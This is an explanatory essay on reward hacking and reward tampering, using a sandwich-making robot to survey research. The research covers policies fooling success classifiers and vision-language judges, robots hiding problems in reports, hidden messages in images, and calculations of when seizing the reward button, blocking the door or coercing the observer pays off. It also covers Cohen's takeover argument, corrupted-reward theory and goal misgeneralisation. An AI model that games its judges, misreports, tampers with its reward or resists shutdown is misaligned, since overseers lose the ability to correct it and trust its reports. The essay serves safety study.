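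Even an overseer who is cleverer than the system may need a report. Their example is a program that writes novels. It can copy an existing book and reword it, which is much easier than detecting the copying, so even a cleverer reader could miss it. A list of the works the novel draws on would make her job far easier.

In another, more extreme example from the agenda, a system produces pictures of cats and hides encrypted messages in the least significant bits of the pixels, which would otherwise be random. Without the key, an overseer can't tell these pictures from ones with no hidden message, however clever she is.

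Getting the robot to report truthfully is hard. If the observer's rating of the sandwich is the only reward, admitting that the ham was on the floor lowers that reward from 0.9 to 0, and training teaches the robot not to mention the ham. The robot therefore needs a separate reward for informative reports, even when they lower the sandwich's rating. Someone still has to check whether the report is true, which again means cutting the sandwich open, though they can use the report to decide where to look.

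Taylor and colleagues left open what form a report should take to expose misbehaviour that nobody thought of, and how to train a system to produce a good action and an honest report at the same time. A form that lists only foreseen problems, such as dropped ham, has no place to report the sponge. Eight years later, Lang and colleagues wrote that a related problem, getting a system to reveal what it has represented about the world, was still unsolved. Reports that don't match the opened sandwiches are at least easy to count. If the reports mention fewer problems over time but people find as many as before when they cut the sandwiches open, the robot is learning to write reports that look good instead of learning to make good sandwiches.

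### Fooling a success classifier

The judge is often a program, and a robot can fool a program too. The simplest kind is a success classifier, which learns from example pictures to estimate the probability that a new picture shows the finished task. The reward is the logarithm of that probability.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that this goes wrong because the examples cover only a small part of what the camera could record. During training, the policy reaches situations unlike any of the examples, where the classifier may wrongly output a high probability. The learning algorithm then reinforces the actions that led there. This might happen, for example, when the gripper holds a slice of bread right up to the lens.

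An early remedy was to turn the robot's own attempts into examples of failure. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, ask a person only for examples of the finished task, and then repeat three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Train the classifier to distinguish the person's examples from these new recordings.
3. Train the policy on the updated classifier.

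If the robot starts holding bread up to the lens, those pictures are added to the failures in the next round and the trick stops working. But this method, known as VICE, also labels the robot's pictures as failures when its sandwiches are perfect. Ideally, the classifier then can't tell those pictures from the person's pictures of perfect sandwiches and gives them all about 50%, which is still more than a fake gets. But it may also learn to tell them apart by some irrelevant difference.

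*Self-Improving Robots* (2023) describes a successor that takes its examples of success from the last moments of human demonstrations. If the classifier is very good at telling these examples from the robot's attempts, the reward can become sparse, and the robot then gets little indication of which attempts were better.

VICE also needed a lot of data and training, usually around 50,000 example images and millions of steps of experience, according to Singh and colleagues. At regular intervals during training, their own version takes the images recorded since the last question, picks the one the classifier rates most likely to show success, and asks a person whether it does. This worked better than asking about the images on which the classifier was least certain, because a policy exploits failures that the classifier mistakes for successes, and those are among the images it scores highly.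 With 25 to 75 such questions per run, a real robot learned to push mugs onto coasters, put books on a shelf and drape cloth over an object in one to four hours.

These methods are good at removing fakes that a person can recognise. But the person who answers the questions sees the same camera image that the classifier uses. If a neatly closed sandwich has no cheese in it, the image won't show that, and both will label it a success.

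### Fooling a vision-language judge

Today's judges are mostly vision-language models, trained on far more than a few thousand pictures of one task, but they still make mistakes that a policy can exploit. Lee and colleagues, who built the RoboReward judges, found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot holding a toy above a towel instead of placing it on the towel, and only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

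In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on such a judge in simulation. They used Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model, to decide from video whether a robot arm had finished assembling a nut. The judge often marked the task as complete too early. The policy's reward kept rising during training, but in five runs it never completed the task.

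They then improved the judge by rewording its instruction. They cut a few successful demonstrations into clips that stopped at every possible moment, so nearly all the clips showed an unfinished task. A second model proposed new wordings, and the system kept a wording only if it improved the judge's decisions on the clips. In scoring those decisions, the system gave 100 times more weight to rejecting unfinished attempts than to recognising finished ones. On a task of picking up a can and putting it in its place, the judge had accepted 26.1% of unfinished clips and now accepted none, but the share of finished clips it recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%.

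That was a good trade, because policies trained on the reworded judge did clearly better in simulation. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, they did about as well as policies trained with a hand-written success test. But every failure among the clips came from a successful demonstration that hadn't finished yet. Demonstrations never contain a faked success, so the judge's zero false successes on those clips don't guarantee that it would reject one.

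A judge's average accuracy can therefore be misleading, as Wan, Yue and colleagues point out in *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour. When a judge only ranks recordings made without access to its scores, its errors tend to average out. But in training, the policy in effect searches for high scores, and one rare type of mistake by the judge may be enough to ruin the reward. Wan and colleagues found no shared benchmark of how easily a policy can exploit different robot judges, and each judge's developers test their own.

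*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly for two current judges, Robometer and the larger RoboReward model. In simulation, a robot had to open the middle drawer. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in another 14.1% it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open. Training on Robometer raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on RoboReward raised successes by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the task, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

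The policies behaved similarly on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row:

| Source of reward in training | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening another drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of the task | 20.0% | 10.0% |

This is harder to notice than the nut that never got assembled, because the success rate does go up. Anyone who checked only successes would conclude that training was working. The judge, Robometer, also looked accurate beforehand, because it scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But when the failure was a wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Most failures achieved very little and were easy to score, which raised the average.

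The explanation fits the sandwich too. Luo and colleagues consider training that rewards a high score but penalises moving too far from the starting policy. The ideal result multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that depends on its score:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a robot told to make a cheese sandwich makes one 20% of the time, makes a ham sandwich 15% of the time and otherwise makes a mess. The judge gives these 0.65, 0.60 and 0.20, so it has the order right. With β = 0.5, cheese sandwiches rise to 33% and ham sandwiches to 23%. Both grow at the expense of the mess, because both score well above the average of 0.35. If ham scored highest of all, strong enough training would eventually replace the cheese sandwiches as well.

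This suggests a test that needs no training. A person sorts the starting policy's attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, then compares the judge's average score for each group. If wrong-object failures score above the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. In the drawer task, Robometer gave them an average of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. The test takes 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run takes 5,040. It was right in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues tried it, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. All nine came from two simulated tasks, so we don't yet know how well the test works in a cluttered kitchen.

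They also found a fix that needs no human labels. After each simulated attempt, they moved every object the instruction didn't mention back to its original place, rendered the pictures again and had Robometer score those. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then got no credit for it. Training on these scores produced about as many successes as training on the simulator's record, and hardly any extra wrong-drawer failures. A robot told to make a cheese sandwich would likewise get no credit for adding ham. It could still hide a bad cheese sandwich under the top slice, because bread and cheese are both part of the task and would stay where the robot put them.

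## Why taking over the reward button can pay more than making sandwiches

A robot that takes the reward button can get reward without making a sandwich or even faking one. Whether trying to take the button yields more reward than making sandwiches depends on factors such as how long the episode lasts and how likely the robot is to succeed.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to collect more reward, so it is useful to know when taking over the reward button would give the highest return. Training may not produce the policy with the highest return, though, and a trained robot may not be seeking reward at all.

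### When the button pays more

Suppose a sandwich takes 10 steps to make and earns a reward of 0.9. Taking over the button takes 20 steps and succeeds with probability q. If the attempt succeeds, the robot presses the button at every step from then on and gets a reward of 1 each time. If it fails, someone switches the robot off and it earns nothing more.

In an episode of 100 steps, the robot can make ten sandwiches and earn 9. If it goes for the button instead, it has 80 steps left in which to press it, so its expected return is 80q. The button pays more when

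80q > 9, or q > 0.1125

A robot with a one-in-eight chance of getting the button would therefore have a higher expected return by trying for it than by making sandwiches.

Shorter episodes favour sandwiches. In 25 steps the robot can finish two sandwiches and earn 1.8, while the button pays for only five steps, so q has to exceed 0.36. In 20 steps, the robot has no time to press the button after seizing it, so sandwiches always win. For an episode of T steps, where T is a multiple of 10 and greater than 20, the threshold is

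q = 0.09T / (T − 20)

At 1,000 steps this is about 0.092. It never falls below 0.09, which is the reward per step from making a sandwich divided by the reward per step from the button. Lengthening an episode therefore makes the button much more attractive when the episode is short, but makes little difference once it is long.

The button earns so much reward here because the robot can press it at every step, while making sandwiches earns reward only once every ten steps. If the software accepted only one press every ten steps, the button would earn 8q over 100 steps, which is less than 9 even if the robot is certain to get the button.

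With Taylor's single rating at the end, capped at 1, making a sandwich gives a reward of 0.9 and going for the button gives q, so the button is better only if q exceeds 0.9. The length of the episode no longer matters, as long as the robot has time to reach the button. If the reward arrives as soon as the robot has finished, a discount factor of 0.99 raises the threshold to 0.995, because getting the button takes ten steps longer than making a sandwich. With these numbers, a single capped rating gives quite good protection. But the cap is part of the reward channel, and if the robot could change the recorded rating to 100, going for the button would be better with any chance of success above 0.9%.

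The thresholds also depend on what happens when an attempt fails. Suppose people don't switch the robot off but just lead it back to the counter. In the 100-step episode it can then make eight sandwiches in the time that remains, worth 7.2, and the condition becomes

80q + 7.2(1 − q) > 9, or q > 0.025

With a single final rating, the robot could make the sandwich first and then go for the button. If a failed attempt didn't affect the rating, the robot's expected return would be 0.9 + 0.1q, where q is its chance of success, so trying would raise the expected return even if q were very small.

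The trainers could instead punish failed attempts. With a penalty of 80 for failing, the threshold in the 100-step episode rises to about 0.56. But a robot that succeeds controls the reward and avoids the penalty, so the attempt is still worthwhile if q is big enough. The trainers also have to recognise an attempt. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski writes that they would need to know in advance everything that deserves punishment, since the system keeps getting smarter while the circuit that rewards it stays the same.

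### Better sandwiches, then none

As the robot becomes more capable, it gets better at making sandwiches and also at getting hold of the button. Its ratings can't go above 1, but its chance of getting the button may rise from almost nothing to near certainty. With made-up numbers for four robots of increasing capability, the expected returns over 100 steps might look like this:

| Reward per sandwich | Chance of getting the button | Return from sandwiches | Return from the button |
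|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.80 | 5% | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.95 | 20% | 9.5 | 16.0 |

The first three robots earn the most reward by making sandwiches, and the sandwiches improve from one robot to the next. The fourth robot could make the best sandwiches of all, but it earns more by going for the reward button instead. This is the tipping point that Taylor asked about. Somebody who had watched only the first three robots would expect the fourth to earn about 0.95 per sandwich, because the ratings contain no information about a robot's chance of getting the button until it tries.

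### What arms add

Taylor's talk also describes a system that writes stories and gets its reward from a human reader's score. It can affect the score only through the reader, who has to read the words and then choose to enter the number. It might still win a high score dishonestly, and MIRI's text mentions that a system much smarter than the reader may be able to manipulate or coerce her.

The robot works in the same room as the button, the wiring and the observer. It can use the gripper that opens jars to unscrew the button's casing, and the knife that cuts sandwiches to cut a cable. If it is strong enough to carry a sack of flour, it can probably push past a person. Trainers can't easily teach it to make sandwiches without also teaching it skills that help it take the button. This is why, in the table, the chance of getting the button rises with the quality of the sandwiches.

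The robot could also force the observer to press the button. If the button responds only to her fingerprint, the robot could hold her finger against it or block her way out until she presses it. A second camera or a scale under the plate would not help, because these only show her whether there is a sandwich, and she would already know there isn't one.

Replacing the button with a reward model doesn't remove the problem, because the model is a program running on a physical computer. A robot might alter the program or its output, or interfere with the ratings people use to retrain it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term *feedback tampering* for interference with the training of the reward function. The paper argues that since people can see how such tricks would produce reward, there is no principled reason why a future system designed to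 maximise reward couldn't find them.

The difference between text and physical action is one of degree. A robot may not need to persuade anyone to act for it, but Michael Cohen, who studies the risks of advanced reinforcement learning, argues that a system that only writes text could talk somebody into running a program for it. Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, cites a role-playing experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to persuade an operator to give it wider access. All three operators had believed that nothing he said could sway them, and two gave in. Three games between humans are weak evidence about machines, but they suggest that a person between the system and its reward is not a complete barrier.

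### Holding on to the button

So far, we have assumed that the robot keeps the button until the episode ends. In practice, people would try to take it back. Suppose they have a 5% chance of succeeding permanently after each press. In the 100-step episode, the button is then worth about 19.7 instead of 80 to a robot that gets it, and the threshold rises from 0.11 to 0.46.

The robot could also block the door before it takes the button. Suppose this adds ten steps and cuts the chance of losing the button to 0.1% per press. The robot then has 70 steps to press it, worth about 67.6, and the threshold falls back to 0.13. If people can take the button back, the robot has less to gain from taking it, but the robot also has a reason to stop them.

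Whether blocking the door is worthwhile also depends on the length of the episode. In a 35-step episode, a robot that doesn't block the door has 15 steps with the button, worth about 10.7. Blocking the door would leave it only five steps, worth about 5, so it does better to start pressing and accept the risk.

A robot that presses its own reward button instead of making sandwiches gives people a strong reason to switch it off, so it has much to gain by keeping them away from its off switch. A robot with exactly the right goal would gain only a little by doing this, because people rarely have a reason to switch off a robot that makes good sandwiches.

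For a capable enough robot with a long enough horizon, the same reasoning applies to taking control of much more than the reward button. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that takes over the world, neutralises people because they threaten its dominance, and then gives itself the maximum reward from then on. A robot whose reward stops counting after 100 steps would gain nothing from such a plan.

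### A limit on the robot's actions

The chance of getting the button rises gradually across the four robots in the table, but in Yudkowsky's toy problem about the apricot, it can jump from zero when the early phase of training ends and the system's actions are no longer limited.

In Arbital's formal version, an action is a list of numbers, and in the early phase software might limit each number to between 0 and 0.5. For the sandwich robot, one of these numbers could be the force of its grip. Suppose the cover over the button opens only at a force of 0.7. While the limit applies, the robot has no chance of getting the button, however clever it is, and recordings from that phase can't show what it would do with the cover open. When the trainers remove the limit so that the robot can open stiff jars, it immediately gains some chance of getting the button.

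The system has to infer the hidden variables that describe the room, such as whether the cover is open, from a complicated camera image and a simple reward signal.

Yudkowsky adds conditions that rule out some trivial solutions. The system has to use its wider range of actions to put out apricots more effectively, so switching off its learning at the end of the early phase doesn't count. It also has to be able to interfere with every sensor eventually, for instance by putting a television screen in front of the camera. Otherwise, a system that had only learned to make the camera show an apricot would be indistinguishable from one that had learned the intended goal. The same condition applies to any signal that reports tampering, so if the designers of a test add an alarm to the button's cover, the system must eventually be able to disable the alarm.

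### A reward signal that can be wrong

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning theory assumes the reward mechanism lies outside the agent's environment. Under that assumption, the agent cannot take over the mechanism and can get more reward only by changing the environment in ways the mechanism rewards. The paper's analogy is a trainer who gives a bear a fish for doing what the trainer wants. The theory treats the trainer as out of the bear's reach, but a large bear could take the fish.

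Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, extend the theory to cover such cases. Each state s of the environment has a true reward, which reflects what the designers care about, and an observed reward, which is the number the learner receives. A corruption function C connects the two:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

In most states, C leaves the true reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C gives 1 there whatever the true reward is. Holding the button is the same kind of state. They judge a policy by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy that knows the true rewards.

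Their impossibility result says that if any corruption is possible, no policy does well in every case. More precisely, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that every observation stays the same. With the robot's two options, and rewards per step spent in each state, the pair looks like this:

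| | True reward | True reward in the mirror world | Observed reward in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich on the plate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Robot holding the button | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A robot that sees the same numbers in both worlds behaves the same way in both. If it only makes sandwiches, it loses nothing in the real world and 0.9 per step in the mirror world. If it only holds the button, it loses 0.9 per step in the real world and nothing in the mirror world. Splitting its time equally minimizes its worst-case loss, at 0.45 per step in each world.

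The robot's only evidence is the reward it observes, which is equally consistent with the mirror world, where pressing buttons is good and sandwiches are nearly worthless. That world sounds absurd to us because we know what sandwiches are for, but ruling it out requires something other than the observed reward.

Some natural assumptions are not enough to fix this. Everitt and colleagues assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the robot can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have a high true reward. They then construct a set of worlds that meet these conditions, in which an agent that maximises observed reward still has almost the worst possible regret. Its regret per step tends to 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt, so the limit is 0.99 when n is 100.

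An agent built to maximise true reward, using observed reward only as evidence of it, does just as badly in the worst case. Since it can't find out which states are corrupt, it chooses the one whose observed reward looks most promising. In at least one world consistent with its observations, that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward.

#### Learning about the button from somewhere else

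One way out is for the robot to learn about a state while it is in a different one, which Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward for holding the button only while holding it, when the reward is unreliable. The robot in the shower could instead ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower. The sandwich robot could ask, from across the room, how good it is for a robot to be pressing the button with no sandwich made.

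This works if the robot can ask about every state from at least one place that is certain to be safe, or from enough places to take a majority vote. If at most k places give false answers, it needs to ask from more than 2k places. With one unreliable place, it needs three, so that two correct answers outvote the false one. The robot can then learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time, and if it maximises true reward, its average regret per step falls to zero.

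But this guarantee doesn't apply to Taylor's robot, which maximises the number it receives. The robot could learn from a dozen honest people that pressing its own button is worthless and still get more reward by pressing it. Better feedback solves the problem only if the robot's goal changes as well. The theorem also assumes that the corrupt places stay the same. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent can influence the corruption, as a robot could by threatening the people it asks.

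#### Choosing at random among good options

The other proposal keeps the ordinary reward but makes the agent pursue it less hard. It builds on *quantilisation*, an idea Taylor published in 2016. In the simplest version, the agent explores every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least some threshold, picks one of them at random and stays there.

Suppose the sandwich robot finds 50 states that score at least 0.8, and it holds the button in two of them. A robot that maximises observed reward goes for the button every time, while a quantilising one does so 4% of the time. Under the easy conditions that defeated the other agents, and with the threshold set correctly, the long-run regret per step is at most

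1 − (1 − √p)²

where p is the largest share of states that can be corrupt. If p is 0.1%, the regret is at most about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of 25 tiles. Good tiles had a true reward of 0.9. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and empty tiles gave 0.1. They compared quantilising agents, using three different thresholds, with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The average true rewards over 100 runs were:

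| Good tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

Q-learning's observed reward averaged about 0.92 in every case, so anyone who looked only at the reward would have thought it was doing very well. The quantilising agents did much better when there were several good tiles, but individual runs varied a lot because an agent that happened to pick the corrupt tile stayed on it.

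Tampering is much easier in the grid than in a kitchen, because nobody guarded the corrupt tile and the agent could find it by wandering around. For a robot that has to plan a way past people, ways of seizing the button may be rare among its high-scoring options, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that this would favour quantilisation. But a quantilising robot that picks at random from everything scoring at least 0.8 will often make a 0.8 sandwich when it could have made a better one.

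### Two explanations for the same rewards

The Q-learning agent found the corrupt tile by stepping on it. A robot whose trainers have always kept it away from the button can't discover the button's reward that way, so it needs another reason to go there. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne suggest one in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (AI Magazine, 2022).

In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two explanations: its reward is the number on the box, or whatever number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward jumps to 1, the agent has learned that it can get a reward of 1 without improving the world.

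For the sandwich robot, the two explanations are that reward comes from good sandwiches and that it comes from the button going down. The robot can test them by pressing the button with no sandwich on the plate. Suppose getting to the button takes 20 steps as before, nobody stops the robot, and it gives the button explanation a probability of only c. If that explanation is wrong, the robot goes back to the counter, having lost the time to make two sandwiches, which would have earned a reward of 1.8. The calculation is the same as for a failed attempt without punishment, so over 100 steps the test is worthwhile if c exceeds 0.025. Over 1,000 steps, c needs to exceed only 0.002, so even a robot that is nearly certain that reward comes from sandwiches would gain, on average, by testing.

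The robot may go for the reward button even if it never tampered with anything during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how an AI may think of tampering later and reinterpret its past rewards as having come from the reward mechanism.

The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defends one by one in his essay:

1. **The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person.** To outperform a human therapist, for example, it would need ideas about the causes of a patient's depression that were at least as good as the therapist's. Critics object that an agent might do very well without ever thinking about reward, as a chess program can by simply trying to win. Cohen replies that this wouldn't work for an agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games, because it has to work out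 what earns reward in each one.

2. **The agent understands what it can gain by learning, and acts accordingly.** Cohen accepts that a quantilising agent might not, and neither might one whose behaviour stays close to an imitation of people. He has designed a pessimistic agent that avoids the assumption in theory. But he expects imitation to become much less useful once agents are generally better than people, and worries that quantilisation may limit an agent's abilities too much.

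3. **The agent isn't strongly biased against the button explanation from the start.** An agent that had seen nothing but chessboards might be, since "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a description of a computer and the memory cell that records the result. A kitchen robot already needs to understand objects and people, so a button adds little. Cohen also thinks that an agent which dismissed reasonable hypotheses without evidence would be bad at other things too.

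4. **The test is cheap.** A short horizon makes it expensive, because a few wasted steps are then a large part of the total. The test is also impossible if the agent has stopped receiving rewards and knows it. In that case, Cohen expects a capable agent to serve both explanations at once, which here would mean making sandwiches and pressing the button.

5. **If nobody can find a theoretical reason why the agent couldn't take control of its reward, it probably could.** This assumes that the agent has a wide range of possible actions. Cohen's exception is an agent sealed in a room with its operator for the whole episode.

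6. **The agent can beat less capable opponents whenever winning is possible.** It needs this to keep control once people notice. Cohen limits the claim to agents far beyond human level and says he isn't talking about "merely Einstein-level agents".

If all six assumptions hold, the paper concludes that the outcome is disastrous for everyone. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* concludes that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave them none for growing food. The reward itself needs very little energy, but the agent would use more to protect it, because an agent with a long horizon gains from any extra resources that make it even slightly less likely to lose control.

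Cohen considered agents advanced enough to take over the world, built by people who weren't trying to avoid these assumptions. He gave at most a 10% chance that every one of those agents would violate at least one assumption. He described his figures as deliberately optimistic, but they are one person's guesses, written for an essay prize.

The assumptions don't seem equally strong to an outsider. The fifth puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the button is safe, and for some robots they can meet it. If an arm is bolted to a table, its button is in another building and its episode ends after a minute, we can explain fairly precisely why it won't reach the button. Taylor's robot is a harder case because it can move around the same room as the button. It also only needs to keep one observer away from the button until the episode ends, not defeat humanity, so it could reach its tipping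 point long before it had the abilities Cohen has in mind.

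## Whether a trained robot would go for the button

Training may never produce a robot that goes for the button, even if doing so would give the highest return. The robot learns only from episodes that took place, and it may make thousands of sandwiches without ever touching the button.

### What reward strengthens

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that trained agents generally won't try to get reward for its own sake. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If the robot is rewarded just after recognising the bread, reaching for it and closing the sandwich, training makes it more likely to do those things again. Training wouldn't strengthen thoughts about reward if the robot wasn't having any at the time.

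Turner's own example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. If the robot later works out what the button does, he sees no reason why it would press it, because past rewards have strengthened its interest in rubbish and not an interest in being rewarded. He adds that the robot would have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing, and a robot that cares about rubbish could foresee that it would then collect less of it. He thinks many people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

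Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A sandwich robot of this kind would press the button beside an empty plate rather than make a good sandwich that nobody will rate.

Turner answers the common argument that training should eventually produce a reward-seeker, because it selects for high reward, by pointing out that evolution selected for having many descendants but didn't produce people whose main goal is to have as many as possible. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If every rewarded episode ended with a sandwich, training favoured sandwich-makers as much as reward-seekers.

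Theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest return if the agent keeps trying all its options. The Q-learning agent that settled on the corrupt tile could do this because its world had only 25 tiles. A real robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

Turner's argument doesn't make the button safe, though. He quotes another researcher, Quintin Pope, who says an AI might want control of the button to stop people from using it to change its values. A robot that cares only about sandwiches could take the button for this reason and never press it, and the observer would still lose her means of correcting the robot.

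### Accidents, plans and learning on the job

The robot might press the button by accident early in training. How much this matters depends on how often it happens, which a simplified learning rule can illustrate. Suppose that in each episode the robot either makes sandwiches or goes for the button, always successfully, and let p be the chance that it goes for the button. After an episode with the button, the rule changes the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by

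α × (G − b) × (1 − p)

where G is the return of that episode, b is the usual return and α sets the size of the steps. Take the earlier 100-step example, in which sandwiches return 9 and the button returns 80. With α = 0.05 and b fixed at 9, one episode with the button adds about 3.5 to the log-odds when p is small, which multiplies the odds by about 35. Episodes with sandwiches change nothing, because their return is the usual one.

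If p starts at one in a thousand, the first episode in which the robot finds the button raises it to about 3.4%, and the next raises it to about 52%. In 1,200 episodes, as many as Physical Intelligence used for its strict shirt-folding test, the robot has a 70% chance of finding the button at least once. If p starts at one in a million, that chance is only 0.12%, so the 80 has no effect in nearly every training run.

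The button's location therefore matters. If getting hold of the button takes twenty particular movements, and the robot makes each of them 10% of the time, it will succeed by chance once in 10²⁰ episodes. If the button is on the counter next to the jar, the robot may well bump it on the first day. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. He expects the robot to decline to press it by then, but only because he expects the robot to care about its task already.

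A robot that plans can predict what pressing the button would do without first pressing it by accident. It can watch the observer press the button and learn that reward follows. If it scores each plan by predicted reward, it will go for the button as soon as that looks achievable. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that plans to maximise reward, but doesn't think real trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve.

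Whether a planning robot goes for the button depends largely on how it scores plans. Many planners look a few steps ahead and then use a learned value function to judge the resulting situation. If empty plates always preceded low returns in training, the value function may give a low score to a situation where the robot holds the button beside an empty plate, so the robot could plan very well and still leave the button alone. Cohen's robot in the previous section differs because it forms hypotheses about what causes its reward and tests them.

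Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments. He had reasoned that an agent would develop other interests long before it learned what reward was, just as people care about their friends before they hear about the brain's reward system. But language models learn about reward from their training text, before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. The same could be true of a robot that uses a language model to plan.

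It also matters whether the robot keeps learning while people use it. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay that discusses Turner's claim, distinguishes agents whose training stops before deployment from agents that, like people, keep learning. If training has stopped, an accidental press of the button changes nothing, at least in a robot that doesn't plan around reward. If the robot is still learning, the press could start the process in the example above, perhaps years after its makers last checked it.

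### A robot that wants its button pressed

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way the human brain does, argued in 2025 that people could quite easily make such a system want its reward button pressed. He compares the button to an addictive drug. A press is a much clearer target than "a sandwich that this person would be happy with", because it is conspicuous and comes immediately before the reward every time, so the system can easily learn to want it.

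In Byrnes's scenario, the person offers to press the button in return for a piece of work. The AI does the work because it wants the press, until it can seize the button or manipulate the person. He calls this a terrible plan and analyses it mainly to show where it fails.

The AI in this scenario wants the button pressed, which isn't quite the same as wanting reward. Byrnes compares it to a hungry person, who wants to eat, not to have a particular brain signal. Some readers doubted that the desire would stay specific to that button as the AI became cleverer. It might come to want other red buttons pressed, for instance. Byrnes replied that an AI that keeps learning would press the other buttons, get no reward, and lose interest in them.

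He and Turner disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they have different machines in mind:

| | Turner | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The robot hasn't pressed the button, so training hasn't reinforced pressing it | The robot sees other people press the button and learns what follows |
| Planning | Past rewards shape the robot's behaviour directly | The robot plans to bring about situations it has learned to like |
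| Learning during use | The robot already cares about the task and protects that goal | Further learning weeds out any goal that doesn't lead to a press |

Byrnes also describes a setup in which he would expect the AI not to care about a button. The AI sends an email, and people pause it, read the email and decide on a score. When they restart the AI, it receives the reward directly, without first seeing a button press or a facial expression. The AI then associates the reward with sending a good email.

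The robot in Taylor's room is like Byrnes's addict if it watches the observer walk to the button and press it, and remembers this in later episodes. If the episode ends before she enters her rating, the robot never sees a press. People label each episode for Physical Intelligence's robots, and a policy trained that way needn't perceive the labels. This removes the obvious target, but Byrnes still expects problems. He thinks a capable AI could learn to value seeming to complete the task, and learn to avoid getting caught.

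### Five goals that fit the same ratings

In a well-run training programme, every highly rated episode contains a good sandwich, something that looks like one, a pleased observer, a pressed button and a high reward number. A robot that pursued any one of these would have done equally well. The differences appear only in situations that training didn't include:

| Goal | What the robot does when it has the chance |
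|---|---|
| A sandwich | Makes a real one, even if nobody will ever see it |
| Something that looks like a sandwich | Makes a painted sponge if that is easier, and ignores the button |
| A pleased observer | Makes whatever pleases her, and may hide bad news |
| A pressed button | Presses it, even if somebody has disconnected it |
| The reward number | Ignores a disconnected button, and changes the number directly if it can |

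In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) study systems that learn the wrong goal from correct feedback. They define goal misgeneralisation as cases where a system could do the intended task in a new situation, but its behaviour fits a different goal that also fitted the training. The definition covers only behaviour, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether the system wants anything.

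In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated landscape has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gets a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative one for visiting a wrong sphere. During training, the agent learned to follow a partner that knew the correct order. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always went the wrong way. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept getting negative rewards, which it could have avoided by standing still.

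This agent received its past reward as an input, but it kept behaving the same way regardless. That is good evidence for Turner's claim that training on reward needn't produce an agent that seeks reward. But the agent hadn't learned the intended goal either. A sandwich robot with the same fault wouldn't go for the button, but it might do something else that nobody wanted.

According to Shah and colleagues, which goal a system learns depends on its built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the random numbers a neural network starts from. In principle, two robots given identical ratings could learn different goals.

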